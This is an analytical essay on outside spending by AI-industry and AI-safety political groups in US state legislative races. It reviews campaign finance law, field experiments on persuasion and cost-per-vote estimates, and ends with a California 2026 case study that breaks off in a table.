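# Outside spending in state legislative races and how large a majority AI safety bills need

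## How outside money enters state legislative races

The fifty US states have 99 legislative chambers, with more than 7,000 seats in total. In 2026, voters in 46 states filled the seats of 6,155 districts, according to Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections. Most of these races are low-salience, meaning they get little news coverage and most voters know little about the candidates.

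These legislatures also write much of the country's law on artificial intelligence. At least 38 states adopted AI laws in 2025, according to Quartz (2025), and Route Fifty (2026) reported that California was considering more than 50 AI bills while Congress was deadlocked. AI safety bills place safety duties on the developers of the most advanced models. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Industry groups prefer federal rules because one national law could replace differing state duties, and the largest of these groups wants that law to impose only light requirements.

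### Gifts and independent expenditures

A donor can give money to a candidate's campaign, which decides how to spend it, but most states cap these contributions. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that an individual in California may give a legislative candidate up to $5,900 per election. A donor can also pay for advertising, mail or canvassing without coordinating with any candidate's campaign. This is called an independent expenditure, and the law does not limit its size.

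In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress cap gifts to candidates, because a large gift can buy a favor, but struck down caps on spending, which it treated as a form of speech. In *Citizens United* (2010), it extended the same protection to spending by corporations. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the decision, calls the spending it allowed "supposedly independent". Within months, a federal appeals court reasoned that if independent spending does not corrupt, neither do gifts to a group that does nothing else. That ruling led to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. Super PACs made $2.72 billion of the $4.43 billion in independent expenditures in the 2024 federal elections, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2025). Committees that spend on state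 races usually file with state agencies instead, which makes national totals for state races much harder to assemble.

One California Assembly race in 2026 shows how little the state's cap on gifts to candidates restrains a determined spender. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that a candidate's own campaign spent $600,000, while interest groups spent $9.2 million promoting him and attacking his rival. At the $5,900 cap, a campaign needs 102 donors to raise $600,000 and about 1,560 to raise $9.2 million, but a company can give the larger sum to a committee in a single transfer. Texas sets no cap on what an individual may give a legislative candidate but bars gifts from corporations.

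A dollar spent by an outside group is worth somewhat less than a dollar spent by the campaign itself. The group cannot ask the candidate which message to run or which neighborhoods to visit. Broadcasters must also offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, but they don't have to offer those rates to outside groups. This discount matters less in legislative races because a district often covers only a small part of a television market, so much of the money goes into mail and digital ads.

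Super PACs must disclose their donors, but nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not have to. These nonprofits can also run "issue ads" that name a candidate. According to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, a nonprofit that avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" only has to file an annual disclosure of the total it raised. The reported sums for any network that includes such a nonprofit are therefore a minimum.

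### How small the races are

Ballotpedia's *Population represented by state legislators* gives the number of residents per seat after the 2020 census. Dividing $1 million by each figure shows how much that sum, spent on one seat, amounts to per resident.

| Electorate | Residents | $1 million per resident |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire House, one seat | 3,448 | $290 |
| Average state house seat | 61,169 | $16.35 |
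| Illinois House, one seat | 108,667 | $9.20 |
| Texas House, one seat | 194,555 | $5.14 |
| California Assembly, one seat | 494,709 | $2.02 |
| Average US House seat | about 761,000 | $1.31 |
| Texas, statewide | 29.2 million | 3.4 cents |
| California, statewide | 39.6 million | 2.5 cents |

California's legislative districts are the largest in the country, and its state senators each represent 989,419 residents, more than the average member of Congress does. Even so, the governor represents 80 times as many people as an Assembly member. The $9.2 million that outside groups spent in that one Assembly race came to $18.60 per resident. They would have had to spend about $736 million to match that rate statewide.

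No company came close to that. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that Facebook's parent Meta spent about $1.2 million through its California group to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. That is three cents per Californian. CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, listed Chevron, McDonald's and the dialysis company DaVita among the other large donors to one pro-Becerra committee.

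Counting residents overstates the size of a primary electorate, because most residents do not vote in primaries. About 7.3 million Californians voted in the June 2022 primary, or about 91,000 per Assembly district. In Texas that March, about 1.95 million people voted in the Republican primary for governor, or 13,000 per House district, and about 1.08 million voted in the Democratic one, or 7,200 per district. These are averages, and a safely Republican district has more Republican primary voters than a safely Democratic one. A New Hampshire House seat has a few hundred primary voters. A million dollars comes to $77 per voter in the average Texas House district's Republican primary, compared with 51 cents per voter in the statewide primary. The cost per vote changed is higher in both cases, since most of those voters would have voted the same way without the ads.

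Ordinary campaign budgets vary widely from district to district. The $600,000 campaign above was for a hard-fought race in an expensive state. A New Hampshire House seat has roughly 1,400 households, and mailing all of them at 70 cents apiece costs about $1,000. An amount too small to be noticed in a Los Angeles race could fund an entire New Hampshire House campaign many times over.

Johnson and Kimelman put outside spending on California legislative races at more than $128 million by October 29, 2026, compared with $74.2 million in 2022 and nearly $100 million in 2024. That is about $1.3 million for each of the 100 seats on the ballot, but many safe incumbents attracted little of the money, while a few contests drew many millions.

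### Why the primary usually decides

In a large share of state legislative districts, one party is sure to win the November election. Ballotpedia's *State legislative elections without a Democratic or Republican candidate, 2026* (2026) found that 2,005 of 5,807 races in 2024, or 35 percent, had no major-party opposition, down from 41 percent in 2022. The share of safe seats must be higher, because parties often field candidates who have no real chance. OPB's *Only a fraction of House seats are competitive* (2026) attributes the same pattern in Congress to voters sorting themselves geographically and lawmakers using better technology to draw the maps. In a district that one party is sure to win, the voters in that party's primary effectively choose the legislator.

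Many incumbents face no primary challenger. Ballotpedia's *Party control informs state legislative competitiveness trends ahead of 2026 elections* (2026) found that an average of 23 percent of incumbents faced contested primaries in the 31 states with complete candidate lists, the second-highest share since 2010. An early Ballotpedia count from the 2024 cycle, covering four states, found that 2.6 percent of incumbents running again had lost their primaries. An outside group that wants to remove a sitting legislator must usually find a credible challenger first, then overcome the incumbent's name recognition and established donors.

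An open seat, one with no incumbent running, removes that obstacle. All the candidates may start out nearly unknown, and a group can choose among people who are already in the race. The winner then gains the advantages of incumbency just described, so spending on one race may benefit the group for years. In California, the benefit may last until the legislator reaches the state's limit of twelve years in total. In the same 31 states, an average of 17.4 percent of seats were open in 2026, the second-lowest share since 2010. At that rate, roughly a thousand seats would still be open nationwide.

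California uses a top-two primary. Candidates of all parties appear on one ballot, every voter may choose any of them, and the two with the most votes advance to November even if they belong to the same party. A group can therefore spend on a contest between two Democrats in June and again in the fall, when many more people vote.

The system also makes second place valuable. Suppose the only Republican in a safely Democratic district takes 30 percent of the primary vote and five Democrats divide the rest. One of the Democrats might advance with 20 percent. In a primary with 91,000 ballots, lifting a candidate from 15 percent to 20 takes about 4,600 votes. Those votes may decide who wins the seat, because a Democrat who faces a Republican in such a district is nearly certain to win in November.

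### What voters know about their legislators

In *Accountability in State Legislatures* (2023), the political scientist Steven Rogers finds that almost nine in ten American voters do not know who their state legislator is, and that more than a third of incumbents run unchallenged in both the primary and the general election. He also finds that election results have little to do with what legislators did in office.

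In November the party label makes up for much of this ignorance. Voters who have never heard of either candidate can still pick the Democrat or the Republican and get roughly the politics they want. In a primary every candidate has the same party label, so voters have to rely on something else, such as an endorsement, a familiar surname, or recent campaign mail. This is the main reason to expect outside money to have more effect in primaries. It does not show that the money works, since voters who are not following the race may also throw away the mail.

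The ads need not concern the spender's own cause. By August 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the large technology companies, had cataloged more than 175 ads from AI super PACs for federal and state candidates. Most did not discuss AI (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). A legislator who votes for an AI safety bill may therefore face an ad campaign about an unrelated issue.

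### Who is spending on AI

Leading the Future is the largest network on the industry's side. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them. One arm, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, spends on Republicans.

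In federal races, the network raised $80.8 million and made $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 contests, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. Stan reports that it finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank. In April, the network announced that it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Outsiders cannot check this larger figure because one affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

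The network's state spending is smaller and harder to see. Jenkins reports endorsements of 18 Republican legislative candidates in eight states, a pledge of $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and $800,000 for a candidate in the Republican primary for governor of Kansas. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, reports that the network supports legislative candidates through issue ads from Build American AI. The amounts spent on those ads are not disclosed.

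**Meta and Google** have put their money mainly into the states. Meta gave $45 million to a national committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $20 million to a California committee. When Meta announced the national committee, Brian Rice, Meta's vice president for public policy, complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations". By the end of August, Meta had taken back $25 million of the combined $65 million, Anastasakos reports, and a spokesperson would say only that these were "adjustments". California Leads, a separate committee funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million on moderate Democrats in California legislative races.

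Wolffe groups California Leads with Grow California, which spent $24 million on the same kind of candidate. Grow California's main funders, the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, have interests well beyond AI, so not all of its money should be counted as spending against AI bills. Together the two committees spent $41 million and made 30 percent of all independent expenditures on California's legislative races. That is more than half as much as the $79 million that, by Stan's total, AI super PACs on both sides spent on 68 House and Senate seats.

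**Public First**, on the other side, wants stronger safeguards and opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws without adequate federal ones. It is led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Jenkins puts the share from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at $40 million. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not be used on elections, although a gift for other purposes can free other donors' money for campaigns. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect the policies Anthropic promotes would also benefit its business.

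By December 1, 2026, the network's Democratic arm had made $18.49 million in independent expenditures (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and its Republican arm $7.88 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). All of that, about $26.4 million, went to federal races. At the state level, Public First has run ads for Donalds, citing his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws. Leading the Future also supports Donalds for governor.

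## What experiments show about the effect of campaign spending in small races

People who say that money "goes further" in statehouse races often merge two claims: that there are fewer voters to reach, and that each message changes more minds because those voters have less information. The first holds even if a voter in a legislative primary is exactly as hard to persuade as a voter for governor. The second needs evidence, and the main experiments studied other kinds of elections, so applying their results to state legislative primaries means extrapolating.

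### How many voters must switch

If 40,000 people vote in a legislative race and the leader is ahead by 52 percent to 48, the gap is 1,600 votes. Each voter who switches to the other candidate closes the gap by two votes, so 801 switches reverse the result. In a statewide primary with 7.3 million voters, like California's in June 2022, the same 4-point gap is 292,000 votes, and 146,001 voters must switch. In both races, that is just over 2 percent of the voters.

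If each switch costs $200, the legislative seat costs about $160,000 and the statewide race about $29 million, or roughly 180 times as much. If persuasion is also easier in the small race, and each switch there costs $100, the seat would cost about $80,000.

Persuading the opponent's voters to switch is the most efficient way to close a gap, because each switch also takes a vote from the opponent. A group needs 1,601 voters if it instead brings new supporters to the polls or, in a crowded primary, wins over a third candidate's supporters.

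### Voter contact with and without party labels

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) brought together 49 field experiments on persuasion. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mails, phones or visits a random group of voters and leaves a comparable group alone. Researchers then use surveys or precinct results to compare how the two groups voted.

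In general elections, campaign contact in the last two months moved the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.55 points, so even the upper end is only about one voter in 175. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most voters follow their party and by the fall already know all they care to about the candidates.

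In primaries, where party labels don't distinguish the candidates, the average effect was 4.51 points. Kalla and Broockman call the primary effects significant, but the interval for this average runs from −1.40 to 10.42 and so includes zero. The average also depends heavily on one county commission race, which supplied three of the seven estimates. In that race, volunteers' phone calls and visits each appeared to raise support by about 18 points, and the candidate's own visits by 42 points, all with very wide margins of error. An outside group cannot arrange visits by the candidate, because that would be coordination.

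Impersonal contact is closer to what outside groups buy, and its estimated effects are much smaller. Mail in a US House primary raised the incumbent's share by 1.4 points, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.2. Recorded phone calls the day before a state supreme court primary added 0.4 points, which chance could easily explain. The precision-weighted average of these two estimates is about 1.1 points.

Kalla and Broockman's appendix lists the office at stake in each experiment. Their pooled primary estimates come from races for county commission, governor, US House and state supreme court, and none comes from a state legislative primary.

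The cost per vote moved depends heavily on which of these estimates is right. A group that sent five mailings, at 70 cents each, to all 40,000 voters in the legislative race above would spend $140,000.

| Assumed effect of the whole program | Votes switched | Cost per vote moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 points, the general-election average | 52 | $2,692 |
| 1.4 points, mail in the US House primary | 560 | $250 |
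| 4.51 points, the average for primaries | 1,804 | $78 |

The group needs to switch 801 votes. It would fall far short at the general-election rate but win easily at the average rate for primaries. At the rate found for mail in the House primary, it would still lose, although the same program would overturn a gap of 2.5 points. So even if a small electorate keeps the cost of a program low, the program may not change the result.

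Kalla and Broockman also ran new experiments with a canvassing organization. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, an open-seat race, a canvasser's visit raised support for the organization's candidate by about 11 points, as measured a week later. The estimate was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but by then the survey was too imprecise to rule out chance.

In a 2016 experiment in North Carolina, canvassers talked with voters about the presidential and Senate races and had no detectable effect on either. They also left flyers at the same doors about other contests, including a state supreme court race with no party labels on the ballot. Support for the court candidate rose by about 9 points. The margin of error was wide, and some people may have had the flyer in front of them when they answered the survey. Still, the result fits the idea that voters use campaign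 material when they have little other information.

### Are obscure candidates enough?

Obscurity alone does not seem to make voters easy to persuade. Few voters know the candidates in general elections for state legislatures, but campaign contact has not reliably moved votes in those races. The appendix lists several experiments, and none found a gain near election day that researchers could distinguish from zero. In close North Carolina legislative races in 2014, for example, mail changed the vote by 0.01 points, give or take 2.8.

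Early contact with voters can look more successful than it is, because the gains can fade. *Campaign mailers can affect voter attitudes* (Doherty and Adler 2014) tested mail in state senate races. A positive mailer raised recognition of the Republican candidate's name from about 17 percent to 26 percent. According to Kalla and Broockman's reanalysis, mail sent in August raised support by 3 points within days, but the gain had vanished by October. A new round of mail in October had no clear effect. Canvassers in a 2015 special election for the Washington legislature gained 6 points at first, but most of that had faded when voters were surveyed after the election.

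Presidential primaries, by contrast, have no party labels to separate the candidates but get enormous news coverage. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) uses more than 800,000 survey responses from 2000 to 2016. Television markets often cross state lines, so a candidate advertising to one state's voters also reaches people in a neighboring state whose primary is weeks away. Since the candidate is not targeting those viewers, their reactions give a cleaner measure of the ads' effect.

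In a hypothetical even race between two candidates, 1,000 gross rating points of positive advertising, equivalent to everyone seeing ten more ads, raised the advertiser's vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 points. This is about the same as the effect earlier studies found in presidential general elections, or somewhat smaller by the closest comparison, so removing the party label did not make these ads unusually powerful.

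In state legislative primaries, voters can't tell the candidates apart by party and know little about them. The Philadelphia and North Carolina results suggest that these conditions help a campaign, but the campaigns in those experiments used conversations or flyers at the door. Kalla and Broockman suggest in a footnote that interest groups may find it easier to threaten officeholders in primaries than in general elections. This is plausible but has much less experimental support than their finding about general elections.

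### Television advertising by level of office

The best evidence that a race's obscurity matters comes from television advertising. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers more than 4,500 general-election contests from 2000 to 2018. It compares neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. People on either side of such a border tend to be alike but see different numbers of ads, because campaigns buy time for whole markets. The paper tests whether a party did better where it had a larger advertising advantage, after allowing for each county's usual vote.

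The table shows the gain in vote share from airing 100 more ads than the other side. The ranges cover the estimates from the paper's two methods, one using border counties and the other using all counties with data.

| Office | Gain per 100 extra ads, in points | Estimated cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | $365 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | $125 |
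| US House | 0.08–0.09 | not given |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | not given |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | not given |

An ad for state treasurer moved 12 to 19 times as much of the vote as an ad for president. The border-county estimates imply a cost of about $36 per vote, assuming an ad for attorney general costs as much as one for governor and reaches the same voters. The effect of each ad is small, so these results don't clearly contradict Kalla and Broockman, who acknowledged that they had little evidence on television.

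The survey data used by Sides and colleagues support the explanation that people know less about candidates for lower offices. In one series, 1 percent of respondents could not rate the presidential candidates, compared with 20 percent for Senate candidates and 31 percent for House candidates. Advertising reduced that ignorance most in House races. Advertising did little to change which party's supporters turned out, so most of its effect seems to have come from persuasion.

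All of these races had party labels on the ballot, and none was for a state legislature, so applying the results to a legislative primary requires extrapolating on both counts. Ads might be more effective without party labels, and they probably would be in races for lower office. But the cost estimates assume that nearly everyone who sees the ad can vote in the race, which is often false in a legislative district.

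### What money cannot easily buy in a small district

If a television market covers 20 legislative districts of equal size, a group contesting one of them pays to reach all 20, and 19 out of 20 viewers cannot vote in the race. A cost of $36 per vote becomes $720. Television ads waste even more money in a primary, because many viewers inside the district won't vote in it. Mail and digital ads avoid much of this waste, because a group can aim them at a district or at a list of likely voters.

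Digital ads also have limits. In 2012, Broockman and the political scientist Donald Green tested Facebook ads for a little-known Republican challenger for a state legislature. They randomly chose groups of voters defined by age, sex and town, showed them the ads for a week, then had a polling firm interview 2,984 people in the district. The typical person in the targeted group saw the ads about three dozen times.

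People who got the ads were no more likely to recognize the candidate's name, like him or plan to vote for him. Any gain in name recognition was probably no more than about 1.8 percentage points. Conditions had looked ideal for the ads to have an effect, since 85 percent of those interviewed had never heard of him. In a second test, voters who got ads for a Democratic candidate for Congress were more likely to remember seeing something about him online but no more favorable toward him.

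The campaign was willing to spend $150 a day in the legislative race, but Facebook could find only about $40 worth of advertising space among the targeted voters. Total spending for the week was around $200. At $10 per vote, which would be a bargain, that would have won 20 votes. Broockman and Green calculated that detecting an effect that small would take an experiment with about 5 million voters. Their result therefore rules out a large effect but doesn't show whether the ads were worth the money.

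These were small static ads, and campaigns now use much more video. In *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?* (2022), Coppock, Green and Porter randomized a Democratic-leaning group's Facebook and Instagram ads across ZIP codes in Florida in 2018. Users saw the ads more than 1.1 million times and watched them in full more than 100,000 times, and the estimated effect on the Democratic vote was again very small. But this was a general election, so party labels may explain part of the result.

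Heavy spending also has diminishing returns. The first mailing may tell voters that a candidate exists, but by the thirtieth they have already decided or stopped reading. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns in television advertising except at very high volumes, but a single legislative district can attract far more money per voter than the statewide races they studied. Outside groups spent $9.2 million in one California Assembly race in 2026, enough to send every resident, including children, about 26 mailings at 70 cents each. The experiments described here don't cover spending on that scale.

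Most of the experiments also measured the effect of adding one contact, or one program of contacts, to everything else voters were hearing. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many effects too small to detect might add up over a whole campaign. A group that supplies nearly all the advertising in a race voters otherwise hear little about could therefore have a larger effect than the experiments measured.

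The effect of spending also depends on whether the opponent responds. The television estimates measure the effect of one side's advantage in ads over the other. If a group airs 1,000 ads and the opponent airs none, the advantage is 1,000. If the opponent finds a sponsor and airs 900, the advantage falls to 100, even though the group has spent the same amount. In a well-funded race for governor, the two sides often come close to matching each other, but a legislative candidate with a small budget may be unable to respond unless another outside group steps in.

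In a 2006 experiment with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign, the equivalent of ten television ads per person raised his support by 5.4 points, but the gain was gone a week later. Sides and colleagues found that ads in September and October affected November results, but summer ads did not. A group that expects its message to fade therefore has good reason to spend late, which also leaves the opponent less time to raise money for a response.

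### Name recognition and attacks

Voters in a race that gets little attention may choose a candidate because the name sounds familiar. The political scientists Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Zechmeister tested this in laboratory experiments by flashing a fictitious candidate's name on a screen too quickly for participants to notice. Participants exposed to the name supported the candidate more. A key reason seemed to be that a familiar name made the candidate look more likely to win.

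The researchers also ran a test outside the laboratory, which WHYY describes in *Campaign signs influence how we vote more than you might realize*. They put up yard signs for a fictitious county council candidate, "Ben Griffin," on a busy street near a school. A parent-teacher group then surveyed families, and the signs again had an effect. Although the test took place in a real neighborhood, the candidate had no record, no opponents attacking him and no campaign beyond his signs.

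Actual elections give weaker results. Green told WHYY that signs add between 1 and 2 points on average. Two of the four experiments behind that estimate were in low-salience primaries, one for mayor and one for county commission. Kalla and Broockman's appendix lists an estimate of −1.4 points for each, with margins of error far too wide to show whether the signs helped or hurt.

The laboratory effect also disappeared when people learned which candidate was the incumbent. This suggests that buying name recognition is most useful in an open seat. A group opposing a sitting legislator has to overcome incumbency, which voters treat as more informative than a familiar name.

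Attack ads can also help their target by making the target better known. Bird and Peress found that negative ads in presidential primaries generally helped the candidate who ran them. Attacked candidates lost support only if they were already polling well, while those with low support typically gained. Voters seemed to infer that anyone worth attacking had a real chance of winning.

In a two-person race, an attack cannot help both sides, so this risk applies to crowded primaries. Presidential data cannot show whether the risk is larger or smaller in legislative primaries. It could be larger because hardly anyone knows the candidates at the start, or smaller because an unknown candidate has no existing goodwill to soften an attack.

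### State legislatures after *Citizens United*

Experiments usually change one small part of a campaign. Court rulings have changed the rules for whole states, so researchers can study the combined effect of outside money. Before *Citizens United* in 2010, some states banned corporations from making independent expenditures, and many of those also banned unions from doing so. The ruling allowed new spending in these states and changed much less in states that had no such bans.

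*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compared how Republican results in state house races changed in two groups of states after the Citizens United ruling. According to CBS News' *Citizens United ruling has boosted Republicans in state races*, the first group was 22 states that lost their bans, and the second was 28 states that had never had them. If results in both groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways, any extra Republican gain in the 22 states reflects the ruling.

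They found that a Republican candidate's chance of winning rose by about 4 percentage points. The increase was 10 points or more in Michigan, Minnesota, Montana and Ohio, and 15 in North Carolina and Tennessee. These figures measure the probability of winning, not vote share, so an increase of 4 points means about four more victories in every 100 races.

Nour Abdul-Razzak, Carlo Prato and Stephane Wolton reached a similar conclusion with more years of data, writing in The Monkey Cage's *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (2017) that the ruling had won Republicans a substantial number of state legislative seats. Columbia Magazine's *How “Citizens United” Changed Our Politics* reports a gain of 3 to 4 points of the vote and about 5 percent of seats for elections from 1990 to 2015. The gains were larger where corporations were powerful and unions weak. This is consistent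 with business spending having grown considerably more than union spending after the ruling.

A shift of 3 to 4 points in the vote would more than overturn the 4-point gap in the example above. It is also far larger than the general-election effects that Kalla and Broockman found. Part of the difference may be real, because outside money can have effects that the persuasion experiments did not measure. It can pay for turnout work and sustained campaigns, and the prospect of support may attract stronger candidates.

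The comparison between states may also overstate the effect. Republicans were gaining in several of these states for other reasons, and after the 2010 elections they drew new legislative maps in Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. New maps can increase a party's seats even without outside spending. Comparing states over time removes shared national trends, but it cannot remove every change that happened to be stronger in the states that had bans.

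Later work looks at what legislatures did rather than who won seats. *Did Citizens United Cause Democratic Backsliding?* (2024) also compares states and argues that Republicans used their electoral advantage to weaken democratic institutions. *15 Years After Citizens United* (2025), from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, cites new research finding that policy became more favorable to business in the states that lost their spending limits. That finding would matter more to a company worried about a bill.

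These studies are the closest evidence on state legislatures, but they estimate the effect of a legal change across many general elections and many donors, and they don't estimate the cost of a vote or a seat. A party's gain in a general election is also weak evidence about a primary, where a spender chooses between two members of the same party.

### Why a group's win rate does not measure its influence

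The win counts that super PACs announce after each election depend heavily on which candidates they chose to support. In the early 2024 count of four states mentioned above, only 2.6 percent of incumbents seeking reelection lost their primaries. A group that endorsed all of them and spent nothing would have had a success rate of about 97 percent.

A group that backs 20 strong favorites, each with a 90 percent chance of winning, can expect 18 victories even if its spending has no effect. A group that enters 20 evenly matched races and raises its candidates' chances from 50 to 60 percent can expect only 12, two more than without its money. Those 12 victories would also be weak evidence that the second group's spending worked, because its candidates would win 12 or more races about a quarter of the time without it.

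Spending on likely winners can distort statistical studies in the same way. When Sides and colleagues compared presidential results across counties and adjusted only for the year, 100 extra ads appeared to add 0.158 points. The estimate fell to 0.018 when they compared matched border counties, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from the campaigns' choice of where to advertise.

The bias can also make outside spending look less effective than it is. Donors often rush to help candidates who are in trouble, and attackers concentrate on opponents who look strong. Candidates with the most outside support may therefore lose more often than others even if the money helped them, so a long list of defeats is no better evidence of the money's effect than a long list of wins.

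Polls taken before the spending began give a better starting point. If a candidate trailed by 12 points and lost by 2, the money may have moved many votes, even though a win rate counts the race as a failure. But an endorsement, a scandal or something else may also have shifted votes during that time. Good early polls are also rare in races that get little attention, where outside money might matter most.

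Kalla and Broockman propose a stronger test, in which a party committee could randomly choose which legislative districts to target. A super PAC could do the same with 20 similar open-seat primaries, spending in ten chosen at random and not in the others. It would learn more from the vote shares than from the number of wins, but it would have to stay out of ten races it wanted to influence.

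## California in 2026: legislative seats and the governor's race compared

Super PACs choose their races rather than entering them at random, so the closest thing to a controlled comparison is California's primary of June 2, 2026. Technology donors backed a candidate for governor and a slate of legislative candidates on the same ballot, under the same top-two rules. Their candidate for governor, San Jose mayor Matt Mahan, took about 4 percent of the vote, while almost all the Democrats they favored for the legislature won seats.

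We should expect this result if money has more effect in small races, but also if the donors picked likely winners for the legislature and a long shot for governor. The individual races help to tell these explanations apart.

### The governor's race

Published totals for the money behind Mahan range from about $34 million to $50 million. Such totals can differ because some include a candidate's own campaign and others count only outside groups. The comparisons below use both figures, and the conclusions are the same with either.

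The California Secretary of State (2026) counted 9,446,461 ballots in the June primary, up from 7.3 million in 2022. Spending in support of Mahan therefore came to between $3.60 and $5.29 per ballot cast. He received four percent of the vote, or about 378,000 votes, so the spending came to between $90 and $132 per vote he received.

These prices are fairly typical. Sides and colleagues estimated that television advertising in races for governor costs about $125 per vote. At that rate, Mahan's money would buy between 272,000 and 400,000 votes, which is close to his actual total. The match is partly luck, since the estimate comes from general elections and some people would have voted for him anyway. Still, his money may have worked about as well as campaign money usually does in a race for governor, and he fell far short of reaching the November ballot.

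One percentage point of the statewide vote was about 94,000 ballots. If second place had required 20 percent, Mahan would have needed another 1.5 million votes, which at $125 each would have cost about $189 million. Xavier Becerra, a former US health secretary, and Steve Hilton, a Republican commentator, advanced. Other expensive campaigns also failed, and the Turlock Journal's *Five takeaways from California's election, from Congress to the governor's race* called election night a bad one for self-funded campaigns.

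### The legislative slate

The two main technology committees, Grow California and California Leads, spent a combined $41 million on legislative races. Wolffe counts at least nine business-backed Democrats who won seats, while the article's summary gives the number as ten. One is Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember supported by a Meta-funded committee.

The $41 million works out to $4.1 million to $4.6 million for each of the nine or ten winners. This is a rough figure because other business groups also helped these candidates and the two committees spent some of their money on candidates who lost. At that rate, the money behind Mahan would have covered the spending on seven to twelve winning legislative candidates.

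The table compares the governor's race with three legislative contests.

| Contest | Spending for the favored candidate | Votes cast | Dollars per vote cast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor, June | $34–50 million | 9.45 million | $3.60–$5.29 | About 4 percent, eliminated |
| Assembly District 12, June and November | Nearly $4 million | 359,984 | $11 | Led in June, lost in November |
| Senate District 10, June | $3.41 million | About 236,000 (average for a Senate district) | $14 | Advanced, won in November |
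| Assembly District 67, June | $9.2 million | 89,806 | $102 | Advanced by 1,995 votes, won in November |

Spending per vote in District 67 was 19 to 28 times Mahan's. Matching that rate statewide would have cost about $968 million.

### District 67: $9.2 million in eight weeks

District 67 covers parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. Its seat was open because the incumbent had reached the term limit. In April, the leading Democrat appeared to be Ada Briceño, a hotel workers' union leader who had once chaired the Orange County Democratic Party. The state party had endorsed her, and internal polling showed her solidly ahead of her closest Democratic rival, Mark Pulido.

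Between April 9 and the primary, interest groups spent the $9.2 million mentioned earlier, or about $170,000 a day, promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño. Wolffe reports that most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Two cardrooms (local gambling businesses) spent $500,000 to support Briceño.

Republican Paulo Morales finished first in June with 28,372 votes. Pulido came second with 23,236 and Briceño third with 21,241, so she missed the November ballot by 1,995 votes. Briceño told Wolffe that the money spent against her was the reason Pulido advanced.

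She is probably right. Briceño would have finished second if 998 of Pulido's voters had chosen her instead. That is 1.1 percent of everyone who voted, about the average effect that experiments found for mail and recorded calls in primaries. Pulido's supporters spent far more than the campaigns in those experiments, so they probably moved at least that many people. The internal polling also suggests this, although campaigns' own polls tend to flatter their candidates and Wolffe gives no numbers.

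The money was also very inefficient. If it switched only the 998 votes that decided the outcome, each vote cost about $9,200. If Briceño had instead led Pulido by 10 points in April, the spending would have switched about 5,500 votes, at roughly $1,700 each. Even if Pulido owed all his votes to the outside groups, they paid $396 per vote.

At $125 per vote, $9.2 million would have won 73,600 votes, or four-fifths of all the votes cast in the primary. The spending clearly had a much smaller effect, so most of the money must have gone to reaching the same people repeatedly or people who were never going to vote for Pulido.

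Some of the spending probably also came too late. Three of the committees had spent about $3.6 million by May 14, so as much as $5.6 million of the total may have been spent in the last 19 days. California counties mail out ballots about four weeks before an election, and 89 percent of the state's June voters used mail ballots. By the end of May, many of the people who saw the ads had already voted.

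### How the top-two primary removes a rival

In November, Pulido beat Morales by 64.5 percent to 35.5 in a district that the Democratic candidate for president had carried by 10 points in 2024. Briceño would very likely have beaten Morales too, so the June vote between the two Democrats effectively decided who would hold the seat. After losing in June, she couldn't run as a write-in candidate, because California doesn't allow write-in votes for legislative seats in November.

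A group that wants to keep a candidate out of the legislature therefore gains much more if she finishes third in the primary than if she finishes second, because second place gives her five more months to campaign and a larger electorate. In two other Assembly districts, the more progressive Democrat narrowly advanced from the primary.

| District | Progressive candidate | Place in June | Votes from the cutoff | November |
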